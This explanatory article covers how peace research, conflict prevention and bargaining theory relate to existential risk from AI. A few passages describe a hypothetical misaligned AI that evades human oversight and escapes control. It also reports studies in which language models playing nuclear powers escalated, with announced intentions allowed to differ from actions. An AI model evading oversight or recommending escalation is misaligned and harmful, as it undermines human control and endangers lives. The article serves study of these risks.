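# Conflict prevention and institution-building as ways to reduce existential risk from AI

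## Peace research and existential risk from AI: the background

Peace research, also called peace and conflict studies, is the academic study of what causes war and violence and what prevents them. Researchers ask why rivals misread each other, why they sometimes fight when a bargain would have left both better off, and whether inspections, mediation or standing institutions keep disputes from turning violent. In recent years a few writers have proposed applying this knowledge to advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Relations between states could affect whether humanity survives the technology, because governments may race each other to build powerful systems, go to war over them, or fail to agree on what to do about a system that has escaped human control.

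### What peace research is

Noah Taylor, a peace educator at the University of Innsbruck, traces peace research to the study of international relations, which developed with difficulty after the First World War and did not prevent the Second. Peace movements and pacifist churches such as the Quakers and Mennonites also influenced the field, and by about the 1960s it had become a separate discipline.

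The best-known founder of peace research was Johan Galtung (1930–2024), a Norwegian who trained in mathematics and sociology. Tønnesson, in *From Controversy to Excellence*, dates the founding of the Peace Research Institute Oslo to 25 May 1959 and recalls that its scientific methods and Gandhian interest in non-violence caused controversy from the start. According to Gleditsch's *Johan Galtung at 90* (2020), the institute began as a section of a larger social research institute and became fully independent only in 1966. Galtung also founded the *Journal of Peace Research* in 1964, and its first ten volumes included summaries in Russian. In the first editorial, he wrote that peace research should also be "peace search", meaning that scholars should not only grade existing policies but also use science to imagine better arrangements. Much of the Oslo institute's work has nonetheless been statistical,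 aimed at finding relationships that hold across many conflicts.

Sweden is the other centre of that quantitative tradition. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program has data on armed conflict going back to 1946, and it classes a conflict involving a state as a war once it has caused at least 1,000 battle-related deaths in a calendar year. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) reports 65 conflicts involving states in 2025, more than in any earlier year of the series. Thirteen of these conflicts were wars. Conflicts between states also reached a record, rising from two in 2023 to eight in 2025, but they still made up only about one in eight of the total. Peace researchers learn mostly from civil wars, whereas the worry about AI mostly concerns a handful of great powers.

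Much of diplomats' vocabulary comes from the United Nations' *An Agenda for Peace* (1992), which Boutros Boutros-Ghali, then Secretary-General, wrote at the Security Council's request just after the Cold War ended. It distinguishes preventive diplomacy (stopping disputes from arising, escalating or spreading) from peacemaking (bringing hostile parties to agreement) and peace-keeping (placing UN personnel in the field, until then always with the parties' consent). It adds post-conflict peace-building, meaning support for structures that make a relapse less likely. In what follows, "conflict prevention" means action before violence starts, such as early warning, mediation and preventive diplomacy. The optimism of 1992 reflected a particular moment in the Security Council, whose permanent members had cast 279 vetoes since 1945 but none since May 1990. The United Nations' *A New Agenda for Peace*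 (2023), by Secretary-General António Guterres, says that arms control and crisis management arrangements between the great powers had eroded and that the chance of miscalculation had grown.

Researchers disagree about what counts as peace. *Violence, Peace, and Peace Research* (Galtung, 1969) defines peace as the absence of violence, and violence broadly as whatever keeps people's actual physical and mental lives below what they could be. By this definition, a death from tuberculosis today is violence, since medicine could have prevented it, but a death from tuberculosis in the eighteenth century was not, since it was probably unavoidable. Galtung called violence "personal" or "direct" when someone commits it, and "structural" when no one in particular does and the harm comes from an unequal distribution of power and resources. Negative peace is the absence of direct violence, and positive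 peace is the absence of structural violence, which Galtung also called social justice.

Martin Luther King had already distinguished between negative and positive peace, as George Washington University's *Negative and Positive Peace Framework* points out. Galtung's broad interpretation of positive peace followed a 1968 article by Herman Schmid. According to Transcend's *Johan Galtung*, Schmid had complained that much peace research dealt only with negative peace.

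Nearly all the tools considered for AI aim at negative peace. Galtung might have found that narrow, since his 1969 article gives arms control and disarmament only "more marginal significance" among the ways to combine negative and positive peace. But a lesser-known idea in the article, "latent" violence, fits the AI case well. Galtung used the term for a situation so unstable that a small challenge would set off large-scale killing, such as Europe under the threat of nuclear war. A world without fighting can still be in that condition. Positive peace matters here too, since an agreement that averts a war over AI might leave control of the technology, and much else, with very few people.

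### Existential risk and the ways AI could cause it

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh's 2025 review of the academic literature, takes this definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and notes that it also covers irrecoverable collapse and some lasting dystopias. Permanence separates such risks from other disasters. Taylor writes that a global recession or moderate warming would cause untold misery but would be endurable, because recovery would remain possible.

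Cremer and Kemp (2024) criticise the second half of the definition in *Democratising Risk*. They argue that the field's dominant school is actually measuring lost value, based on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions that most people do not hold (longtermism gives great moral weight to the far future). They also think it undemocratic for so small a group to define the risk on behalf of everyone. The objection is strongest for scenarios short of collapse, where one has to say which futures would count as a loss. The case for preventing extinction needs no such theory, because few moral outlooks would treat the death of everyone alive as unimportant.

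Three routes lead from AI to an outcome of this kind: loss of control, deliberate misuse, and a war that AI causes or worsens.

In these accounts, loss of control usually begins with misalignment, meaning that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a highly capable system that treats human oversight as an obstacle, evades it, and then alters the Earth's environment on a large scale for its own purposes. Such a system need not be hostile; people would die because its goals gave no weight to their survival. The review calls this the most discussed scenario and the one most directly linked to extinction, but adds that many research leaders think it highly unlikely.

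Researchers disagree about where loss of control starts. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, compared existing definitions and found that some cover any failure of reliable oversight, including failures already happening, while others apply only when there is no clear way to regain control. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as summarised by Inside Privacy, the term covers scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and the conditions that could produce them include the ability to evade oversight and carry out long-term plans. Here the term means a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. A brief escape that engineers contain does not qualify, though it may be a warning, and governments might well want to tell each other about it.

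Misuse of AI requires someone who intends harm. AI could speed up fields such as bioscience faster than people learn to govern them, and advances in those fields already lower the cost and skill needed to make dangerous agents. Groups that would want to kill on a global scale are rare, but ÓhÉigeartaigh cites the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to weaponise anthrax and carried out nerve agent attacks. Estimates of the danger vary widely: one pair of researchers in the review judged extinction from an engineered pathogen extremely unlikely, while the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance at as much as 1 in 30 over the coming century. Neither estimate is specific to AI, and the gap between them suggests how hard the risk is to measure.

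The third route is war. AI could make weapons more destructive or push a crisis toward escalation, and nuclear war is still the most destructive kind. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports one estimate that a nuclear exchange between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine after smoke darkens the sky. Another modelling team expects much less soot and a milder outcome. ÓhÉigeartaigh concludes that nuclear war would probably not cause extinction by itself but would severely weaken the world's ability to handle other threats, and a dangerous AI system would be one of those.

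### AI at the end of 2026

AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, but reliability has not kept up. According to Inside Privacy's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no combination of current methods eliminates failures such as invented facts and flawed code, and agents could make the problem worse because people have less chance to step in before harm is done. In November 2023, the United States, China, the European Union and more than two dozen other countries recognized advanced AI as a shared danger by backing the Bletchley Declaration. The declaration warned that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or accidental, and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns. Some places have since adopted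 binding rules. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires developers to assess and reduce threats that include loss of control.

### The security dilemma, and what the tools do about it

Powerful AI is useful for defence as well as attack, so it can create a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe and respond in kind. Suppose a state builds interceptors to shield its cities from missiles. Its neighbour reasons that the state could now strike first and block any retaliation, so the neighbour builds more missiles. Both states have spent a great deal and now have more reason to fear a war that neither wanted.

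States have several distinct ways of living with this problem. Under deterrence, two governments with armies on either side of a border keep forces that threaten each other, so that neither attacks for fear of a damaging response. Arms control changes the forces themselves, for instance by capping the number of tanks near the border. It usually needs verification, which means checking by inspection or technical means that the parties are keeping the agreement. Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps, such as a hotline or advance notice of an exercise, that make rivals less likely to misread each other. They may leave the forces unchanged. Boutros-Ghali's examples in 1992 were exchanges of military missions, regional centres for reducing risk, and a free flow of information.

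Each of these approaches addresses a different problem between governments. Better information helps when two governments both want to avoid war but each is unsure whether the other does. It does little against a government that has already decided on war. The case for deterrence is stronger there, although deterrence also adds to the fears that drive the security dilemma.

### Taylor's attempt to join the two fields

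Scholars of existential risk and scholars of peace have mostly worked separately, although the bombing of Hiroshima and the antinuclear movement strongly influenced both fields. Before any COVID-19 vaccine was available, Taylor tried to connect the two in a talk to the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. He had spent twelve years in peace and conflict studies, much of it supporting peace processes, and had found plenty of theory about past and present conflicts but very little about the future.

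The talk set out four lines of inquiry: great-power conflict; pandemics, peace and conflict; climate change and conflict; and emerging technology. On great powers, Taylor asked how likely a war between, say, the United States and China would be to pose an existential risk, and which kinds of de-escalation, trust-building or diplomacy would reduce that risk most. If such a war would not be existential in itself, he asked how much it would add to other risks. He placed AI under emerging technology, where his examples were autonomous weapons, an arms race, mass surveillance and the future of work, but not loss of control.

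When a listener asked about dictatorships that become impossible to remove, Taylor answered that a totalitarian state was not necessarily an existential risk but that the subject belonged in the research. By the time of his book *Existential Risks in Peace and Conflict Studies* (Taylor, 2023), totalitarianism had become a fifth line of research beside the original four. There he considers how it could contribute to a great-power war, leave humanity more exposed to other dangers, or lock in one set of values. He also discusses a problem for any plan for global institutions: the structures needed for a coordinated response to a threat could also serve a totalitarian regime. The chapter on technology examines how AI might become an existential risk and what peacebuilders could do about it.

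Asked whether any interventions had been shown to reduce conflict, Taylor said that short-term results can more or less be measured by whether the parties joined talks, whether they signed an agreement, and how often they broke the ceasefire. Measuring results over 20, 30 or 40 years is "quite complex", and he thought the field needed more people with quantitative skills. Annual funding cycles make this harder. Practitioners speak of a "200-year present" that reaches a century or two in each direction, but they write a funding proposal at the start of the year and a report at the end of it. This is a serious gap for existential risk, because funders would be paying for a slightly lower chance, over decades, of something that has never happened.

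### Two questions

Whether peace research can reduce existential risk from AI depends on two questions that are easily confused. The first is whether its tools make war between states less likely or agreements between them more durable. The second is whether peace between states makes AI safer.

Whether conflict prevention works and whether it would reduce existential risk from AI are separate questions. Hotlines and treaties might keep the United States and China out of war for fifty years while a company in one of them, under no foreign pressure, trains a misaligned system and loses control of it. It could also be true that rivalry is the main reason governments will not slow AI development, but that no known tool does much to soften a rivalry of this size. Proposals for new institutions, from a UN body on AI to a Universal Global Peace Treaty in which all states would renounce war, assume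 both that such measures can reduce conflict and that reducing conflict would lower the risk from AI.

Researchers studying wars and agreements have eighty years of data and a long diplomatic record, though both are patchy for great powers. They have no past cases to show whether peace would make AI safer, only arguments about incentives and comparisons with other technologies, above all nuclear weapons. IPIE's *Artificial Intelligence and Peacebuilding* (2025) addresses a different question, whether AI can help peacemakers do their work.

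## How war and rivalry between states raise the risk

A war between states could cause an existential catastrophe directly, for example through nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens. It could also push governments and armed groups to use AI systems before anyone has shown that they are safe. Rivalry could have a similar effect without any fighting if governments and companies cut back on safety work to stay ahead. Governments on bad terms might also fail to cooperate against an AI system that threatens them all.

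### War as a direct cause

In *Great power conflict*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimates a 0.05% to 2% chance that war will directly cause an existential catastrophe over the next century. The range comes from two calculations, which gave very different answers, and a good deal of judgement. 80,000 Hours counts the United States, China, Russia and India as great powers.

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller fitted a power law to battle deaths in wars between states since 1816. On such a curve, small wars are common and enormous ones are rare but not negligible. The median war killed 8,000 soldiers, but a few were so large that the average was 334,000. If the curve keeps its shape at sizes far beyond the Second World War, any given war has at least a 1 in 3,300 chance of killing everyone. At the historical rate of about 50 wars a century, the chance over a century would be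 roughly 1.5%.

80,000 Hours considers this estimate too high. An extinction-level war would be more than a hundred times larger than the Second World War, and leaders would have strong reasons to stop before a war got that far. But the curve may be too optimistic in some respects, since it leaves out civilian deaths and draws partly on wars that armies fought with cannon and horses.

The other calculation adds up the risk from each type of weapon. 80,000 Hours puts the direct existential risk from nuclear weapons at about 0.01% over the next hundred years and guesses that half of it, 0.005%, comes from a major war. It then assumes the same 0.005% each for biological weapons, AI, other future weapons and conventional war, for a total of 0.025%, or 1 in 4,000. The AI figure is little more than a placeholder, because it is copied from the nuclear one.

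80,000 Hours uses these results to estimate a 0.025% to 1% chance of an extinction-level war this century. It then doubles both figures to allow for a war that leaves survivors but changes humanity's long-term path. For instance, an authoritarian victor could use digital surveillance to entrench its rule worldwide. Half of the final estimate therefore depends on deciding which futures would count as a loss, and Cremer and Kemp object to this part of the definition of existential risk.

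A great-power war of any size is much more likely. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of one before 2050 at about one in three, counting any war with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year. Such wars have broken out about twice a century over the past 500 years, which is a 2% chance each year. At that rate, there would be a 20% chance of 80 years without one, so the peace since 1945 is only weak evidence that great powers have become less likely to fight.

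### How smaller wars could draw in the great powers

Most wars do not begin between great powers. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) asks whether researchers are right to pay so little attention to the rest: civil wars, proxy wars, wars between smaller states, and wars between a great power and a weaker opponent. Its null hypothesis is that, as AI advances, these conflicts matter much less than great-power conflict as a source of catastrophic risk. The alternative hypothesis is that the risk from these conflicts is within a factor of ten of the risk from great-power conflict.

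Kempkey and colleagues break this into three hypotheses: more conflict of this kind could make a great-power war more likely, increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, or increase the expected harm from loss of control over AI. They find the null hypothesis poorly supported for the first two and leave the third for further work. However, they don't estimate the risk from great-power conflict itself, so they cannot say whether the risk from smaller conflicts is within a factor of ten of it.

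For the first hypothesis they use two models. Model A follows a single conflict through successive stages:

*great-power wars per year = smaller conflicts per year × share with great powers on opposing sides × share of those that escalate × share of escalations that nobody defuses*

When crisis management works well, a small decline in its success rate can raise the risk of great-power war as much as a large increase in the number of smaller conflicts. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there are 60 smaller conflicts a year and great powers back opposing sides in 10% of them, or 6. If 2% of those escalate towards a direct clash, there are 0.12 escalations a year. If diplomats and commanders defuse 95% of these, there are 0.006 great-power wars a year, or one about every 170 years. If they defuse only 90%, the rate doubles to 0.012, or one about every 80 years. The number of smaller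 conflicts would have to double to 120 a year to have the same effect.

Kempkey and colleagues worry most about this last term. None of the Cold War's dozens of proxy conflicts became a direct war between the superpowers. They interpret this as successful management of a high risk. As evidence that the risk was high, they cite the 1,152 moderately serious false alarms that American early-warning systems produced between 1977 and 1984. They also cite 58 cases where a great power had committed itself to defending an ally, in 41% of which the commitment failed to prevent escalation.

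That is a plausible interpretation, but the absence of a war is weak evidence by itself. At an invented rate of 0.006 wars a year, the chance of no great-power war in 45 years would be about 76%. At 0.012, it would still be about 58%. It is therefore hard to tell from the Cold War record whether the world defuses 95% of escalations or 90%.

According to Kempkey and colleagues, Cold War leaders managed the danger because they had communication channels built over decades, hours rather than seconds to decide, and a shared understanding of each other's nuclear red lines. The superpowers' loose ties to the forces they backed also helped, because a proxy's defeat or recklessness did not automatically draw in the superpower behind it. AI could weaken these protections. An autonomous weapon might attack a great power's forces by mistake, and fabricated video might make a rival's reassurances harder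 to believe.

On the other hand, AI could improve early warning, and proxy warfare can be a form of restraint. Russia fought through proxies in Ukraine's Donbas region from 2014, and the confrontation with NATO escalated only after Russia abandoned that approach in 2022. Kempkey and colleagues conclude that escalation through proxies is "somewhat likely" to raise the chance of great-power war, though perhaps only slightly.

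Model B covers the effect of many conflicts on relations between the great powers:

*great-power wars per year = instability effect × great-power crises per year × chance that a crisis becomes a war*

The instability effect is a multiplier, and a value of 1 means that smaller conflicts make no difference. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the great powers have a crisis every second year and 1% of crises lead to war. An instability effect of 1.5 would then raise the frequency from 0.005 to 0.0075 wars a year, even if none of the smaller wars spread.

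Part of that instability is political, such as shifting alliances and lost trust. The rest comes from military technology, because armies use wars to test new weapons. Ukraine's Avengers system, for example, scans drone footage and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea now share battlefield lessons and components. Kempkey and colleagues are nearly certain that such wars speed up the spread of military AI, but much less sure that this makes a great-power war more likely. Cheap drones have arguably favoured the defender in Ukraine, and arms races do not reliably end in war.

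Five variables appear in both models, so a measure that improves one of them could reduce the risk in more than one way.

| Variable | Effect within a single conflict | Effect on relations between great powers |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of information | Bad information makes it harder to negotiate a way out | Disinformation erodes trust |
| Time for decisions | Autonomous weapons leave less time for human judgement | A crisis moves faster than diplomats can |
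| Perception of threat | Fear of the outcome draws great powers in | Exaggerated threats raise everyday tension |
| Spread of capabilities | Better-armed groups fight wars that attract great powers | Technology from war zones shifts the military balance |
| Erosion of norms | Governments intervene and use force more readily | Crises start and escalate more easily |

Hotlines and advance notice of exercises act mainly on the first three variables. They would do little about the spread of drones.

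Kempkey and colleagues model the risk of terrorism as the rate of attempted attacks multiplied by their success rate and severity. War zones give armed groups practical experience that they cannot get from a manual or a chatbot. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023. Cartel members have reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion for drone training, although the rise in attacks began before those reports. So far, fighters have brought home hands-on skills rather than knowledge of AI.

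All these judgements are about direction, so when Kempkey and colleagues call an increase "likely", they mean that it will probably happen, not that it will be large. The same trend, such as the spread of AI weapons, can also appear under more than one hypothesis, so adding the effects together could count it twice.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

If AI leaves leaders less time to decide, they may rely more on AI for advice. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested how language models behave under such pressure by having them play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely modelled on the Cold War superpowers. The three models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

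On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one to simulate an accident, and only the side that took the action was told it was unintended.

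Tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, were used in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action that the accident rule escalated to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

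GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so time pressure may not fully explain the difference. Still, a model that seems restrained in an open-ended test may behave differently when it has only a few turns left to avoid defeat.

The rules of the game probably account for much of the escalation. The side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a side that gained enough territory won outright. A model that made concessions would therefore lose territory almost automatically, whereas in a real crisis both governments can gain by stepping back. Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics. Touchent points out in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend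 Nuclear Strike?* (2026) that all the games were in English, and found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese.

A much larger test had less alarming results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios with real countries as the decision-makers and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time. Individual models chose either a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers.

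Payne's 95% is higher partly because it counts whole games rather than single choices. Games in his tournament averaged about 31 choices, and if each choice independently carried a 2% chance of a nuclear strike, just under half of all games would include at least one. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the rules, the back-and-forth between opponents and the different models, since only GPT-5.2 was used in both studies.

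Jensen and colleagues also found that models were inconsistent. When asked the same escalation question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States, a difference that might partly reflect real doctrine. The test had no human answers for comparison, and its fixed options may have made the models look less cooperative than they would be in a negotiation. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control and proposed conditional cooperation each time.

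Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. The more immediate danger is that leaders in a crisis receive AI advice that would have been different if their staff had asked the same question again.

### War as a pressure to deploy unsafe AI

The third hypothesis of Kempkey and colleagues is that war makes loss of control over AI more likely. Wartime leaders who are short of time and people might deploy an AI system before anyone has properly tested it, and might give it wider powers, such as access to secret intelligence or permission to act without human approval. If the system were misaligned, the confusion of war would make the problem harder to notice and correct.

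Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative of their hypotheses. They don't quantify it because there is almost no evidence on how war affects loss of control, and any figures would give a false sense of precision. The hypothesis also depends on smaller states or armed groups obtaining AI capable enough to escape control.

Even then, several steps could fail. Commanders may distrust weapons that behave unpredictably, since an error in battle can be disastrous. War also gives nobody a reason to choose unsafe systems if safe ones are just as fast and capable. Kempkey and colleagues are also unsure whether these conflicts would add much to the pressure that ordinary competition in AI already creates.

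The argument seems stronger for a war between great powers, which Kempkey and colleagues do not examine here. The United States and China already have the most capable systems and the computing power to run them at scale, so they would largely meet the condition about access. They would also have more to lose by waiting. But such a war might slow AI development, for instance if fighting over Taiwan cut off the supply of advanced chips.

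### Rivalry without war

Great powers can create new dangers without fighting each other. 80,000 Hours argues that several other risks get worse when countries are very worried about conflict, so it calls high tension an existential risk factor. During the Cold War, the world's stock of nuclear warheads grew from about 300 in 1950 to more than 64,000 in 1986. The Soviet Union joined the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 but kept developing them for decades, and accidental releases from its research facilities killed dozens of people.

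Applied to AI, the argument is that a government that fears its rival's progress will rush its own and neglect safety. AI could strengthen a country's economy, armed forces and influence abroad, so a government might find falling behind unacceptable and even be tempted to strike before its rival pulled ahead. The Cold War cases show that rivalry can lead states to take serious risks with dangerous technology, but we can't infer from them how much safety work a particular AI company would do if the rivalry disappeared.

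Poor relations also make it harder for states to respond to shared threats, even when their disputes have little to do with those threats. In 2022 China withdrew from climate talks with the United States in protest at what it considered American aggression over Taiwan. The same year, after Russia invaded Ukraine, its delegation reportedly hampered efforts to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention.

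An AI system that had escaped control might require faster cooperation than either of those problems. If copies of it were running in data centres in two rival countries, each government would have to decide whether to tell the other what it knew and whether to believe what it heard. Kempkey and colleagues describe similar difficulties in war zones, where outsiders may fail to see that a system is misbehaving, be unable to prove that AI is responsible, or have no safe way to reach the system and shut it down.

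States can cooperate despite tension, as the 1972 treaty shows. But the Soviet programme that followed shows that a signature is of limited use when nobody can check compliance.

### Unsafe AI in a peaceful world

Even someone who accepts these arguments could doubt that peace would make much difference, because a company under no foreign pressure could still lose control of a misaligned system. Competition for customers and investors at home might be enough to make it rush.

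The benefit of reducing rivalry therefore depends on how much of the risk would remain without it. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an existential catastrophe through loss of control is 10% today and would be 7% if the United States and China trusted each other. Rivalry would then account for 3 percentage points, or 30% of the risk. A peace effort that removed a fifth of rivalry's effect would lower the total from 10% to 9.4%. If the risk with mutual trust were 9.5% instead of 7%, the same effort would lower the total only to 9.9%.

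Neither 80,000 Hours nor Kempkey and colleagues estimate this share. The range of 0.05% to 2% cannot be used instead, because it covers only catastrophes that war causes directly and leaves out the possibility that hostility leads someone to deploy a dangerous AI system by mistake.

80,000 Hours leans towards working on specific dangers rather than great-power conflict. Easing tension between great powers could reduce several risks at once, but 80,000 Hours roughly guesses that lowering the chance of conflict is at least ten times harder than lowering a specific risk, such as a biological catastrophe, by the same amount. It therefore advises most people to work on great-power war only if they would be at least two or three times more effective there, though it admits that the calculation could easily be wrong.

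How much rivalry between states adds to the risk from AI depends largely on what companies and governments would do with the extra time if they no longer feared a foreign rival. If they would use it to test their systems and delay the dangerous ones, rivalry is responsible for much of the risk. If commercial competition would keep them moving just as fast, better relations would do little to prevent an AI emergency, though they would still make one easier to respond to and reduce the danger of war.

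## Why rivals race or fight when both would gain from restraint

Rivals often race or fight even when restraint would leave all of them better off. Political scientists and economists have modeled how this happens. In some models, the rivals don't know enough about each other. In others, they understand each other perfectly but can't rely on each other's promises.

### War as a failed bargain

War kills people and destroys property, so both sides would do better to agree in advance on whatever settlement a war would produce and skip the fighting. The political scientist James Fearon examined why they often fail to do so in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He argued that an explanation of war must show why the two sides could not find a deal that both preferred to fighting. It isn't enough to show that a government expected to gain more from a war than it would lose, or that no world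 government existed to stop it.

Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 1, which they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, B wins the whole prize with probability 0.6, and the war does damage worth 0.1 to each side. On average, war is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to B and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to A. B therefore prefers any share above 0.5 to war, and A prefers any share above 0.3, so both prefer any split that gives B between 0.5 and 0.7 to war. Fearon calls this the bargaining range, and its width, 0.2, is the combined damage from the war.

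This result assumes that leaders do not enjoy gambling with everything they have and that the prize can be divided. Fearon doubts that indivisible prizes cause many wars, because states can add money or concessions on other issues, and they have sometimes bought territory outright, as the United States bought Alaska from Russia. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that even if two states cannot divide a prize, they could hold a lottery with the same odds as a war and avoid the damage of fighting. The problem is that the loser might refuse to hand over the prize.

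Fearon allows that some leaders are irrational, and that some profit from wars while their citizens bear the costs. But for governments that are rational and bear the costs themselves, the two main explanations left for war are private information and commitment problems.

### What rivals cannot tell each other

Private information is what leaders know about their own forces or willingness to fight that their rivals do not. Suppose A believes B's chance of winning is 0.3 when it is actually 0.6. A will then concede at most 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, while B will accept no less than 0.5, so they fight even though a deal was available.

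B could try to correct A's mistake by announcing its strength, but a weak B would make the same announcement. Fearon shows that when bluffing carries no penalty, A generally learns nothing useful from such announcements and makes the same demand as before.

Shortly before the First World War, a Russian warning to Germany had little effect because German leaders knew that Russia had a reason to bluff. On 21 July 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

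A state may also have good reasons to hide its strength. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. It could not easily share this knowledge, because Russia had no reason to believe boasts, and Japan would have ruined its plan of attack by revealing it. A government with a secret advance in AI might face the same problem, because a convincing demonstration could help its rival copy the system or defend against it.

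A costly signal can show a state's intentions more convincingly than words, because it is an action that a state with other intentions would lose too much by taking. Mobilising troops can show that a government is willing to fight, but it can also bring war closer.

Better information does not always prevent or end a war. Powell notes that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, although after a few years of fighting each side usually has a good idea of what the other can do. In 1939 Britain became more willing to fight as it learned more about Hitler, because it concluded that no concession it could accept would satisfy him.

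### What rivals cannot promise

In a commitment problem, two sides would gain from a deal, but one cannot credibly promise to keep it. Fearon's main example is preventive war, in which one side attacks now because it expects its rival to be much stronger later.

Suppose the prize in the earlier example is worth 1 in each of two periods, and the winner of a war keeps it in both. A is growing stronger, so B's chance of winning will fall from 0.6 in the first period to 0.05 in the second. If B fights now, it can expect 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. If B keeps the peace, A can give it at most the whole prize in the first period, worth 1. In the second period, B would accept no share, because it could expect only 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05 from war. If A sets the terms in each period, as the rising state does in Fearon's model, it will then offer B nothing. B therefore attacks in the first period, because peace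 is worth at most 1 to it and war is worth 1.1.

Yet both sides would do better if B received 0.6 in each period. B would end up with 1.2 and A with 0.8, compared with 1.1 and 0.7 from war. A would promise this today, but B knows that A would have an incentive to break the promise once B was weak.

B fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not fear an attack or think A especially greedy. According to Fearon, German leaders had this kind of worry in 1914, when they expected growing Russian power to threaten Austria-Hungary's position in the Balkans. He thinks the worry made them more willing to risk war but did not cause the First World War by itself, since they apparently hoped that Russia would back down.

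A large advantage from striking first creates a similar problem. In the one-period example, suppose B would win with probability 0.75 if it struck first, but only 0.5 if A did. B would need a share of at least 0.65 to hold back, but A would attack if B's share were above 0.6. No division would keep both from attacking, even though each would prefer a peaceful division to war if it could trust the other not to strike.

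### How large a shift in power leads to war

Powell found a condition that covers both preventive wars and first strikes. Bargaining must fail when one side's power grows from one period to the next by more than the bargaining surplus. Powell measures a side's power by what it can secure by fighting. The surplus is what remains of the total after subtracting what each side can secure this way.

In the two-period example, A can secure 0.7 by fighting now and 0.85 by fighting in the second period, so its power grows by 0.15. The surplus is 2 − 1.1 − 0.7 = 0.2, which is larger, so Powell's condition is not met and war is avoidable in principle. In the second period, A would still prefer peace if it had to leave B a share of up to 0.15, which would raise B's total payoff from peace to as much as 1.15. B attacks in Fearon's version only because A can dictate the later terms. An arrangement that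 left B in control of part of the prize, so that A would have to fight to take it, might prevent the war.

Commitment problems are worse when both sides lose less from fighting. If each side lost only 0.05, the surplus would shrink to 0.1 while A's power would still grow by 0.15, so A could make no credible promise that would satisfy B, whoever set the terms.

The speed at which power shifts also affects whether states fight. Powell discusses a model by Fearon in which each concession makes the other side stronger, as when a state gives up land that its rival can use for defence. If each small concession shifts power only slightly, the weaker state keeps conceding and never fights. War becomes possible when a single concession causes a sudden jump in the other side's power.

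Powell also describes how a state that has to pay for strong defences year after year may decide that one war to remove the threat would be cheaper. An arms race could therefore lead to war even if neither side pulled ahead.

### Would a lead in AI shift power enough?

Economic growth very rarely causes large, rapid shifts in power, according to *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018), but AI could be an exception. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes how the United States might acquire AI that outperforms people at most mental work long before other countries do, partly because a small early lead could compound. Some writers think this could give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power large enough to impose its will on all others and keep doing so. In Fearon's terms, a rival's chance of winning a war would then fall to almost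 nothing, perhaps within a few years or even months.

Patell and Guest stress that such an advantage may not be possible. The leading country would have to protect itself against unacceptable retaliation, which would require several difficult technical conditions to hold at once. But a rival government might attack because it believed the advantage was coming, even if that belief was wrong. It might also assume that a private American company was working for the state. Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's success at the board game Go as evidence of American state power.

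Powell's condition also gives a reason to doubt that nuclear powers would start a preventive war over AI. In one version of the model, war permanently destroys a fixed fraction of everything at stake, and both states care a great deal about the future. If war destroys 10%, a preventive war requires the rising state's chance of winning to increase by more than 11 percentage points. At 20%, the increase must exceed 25 points, and at 50% it would have to exceed 100 points, which is impossible. Nuclear war could easily destroy more than half of what both governments value.

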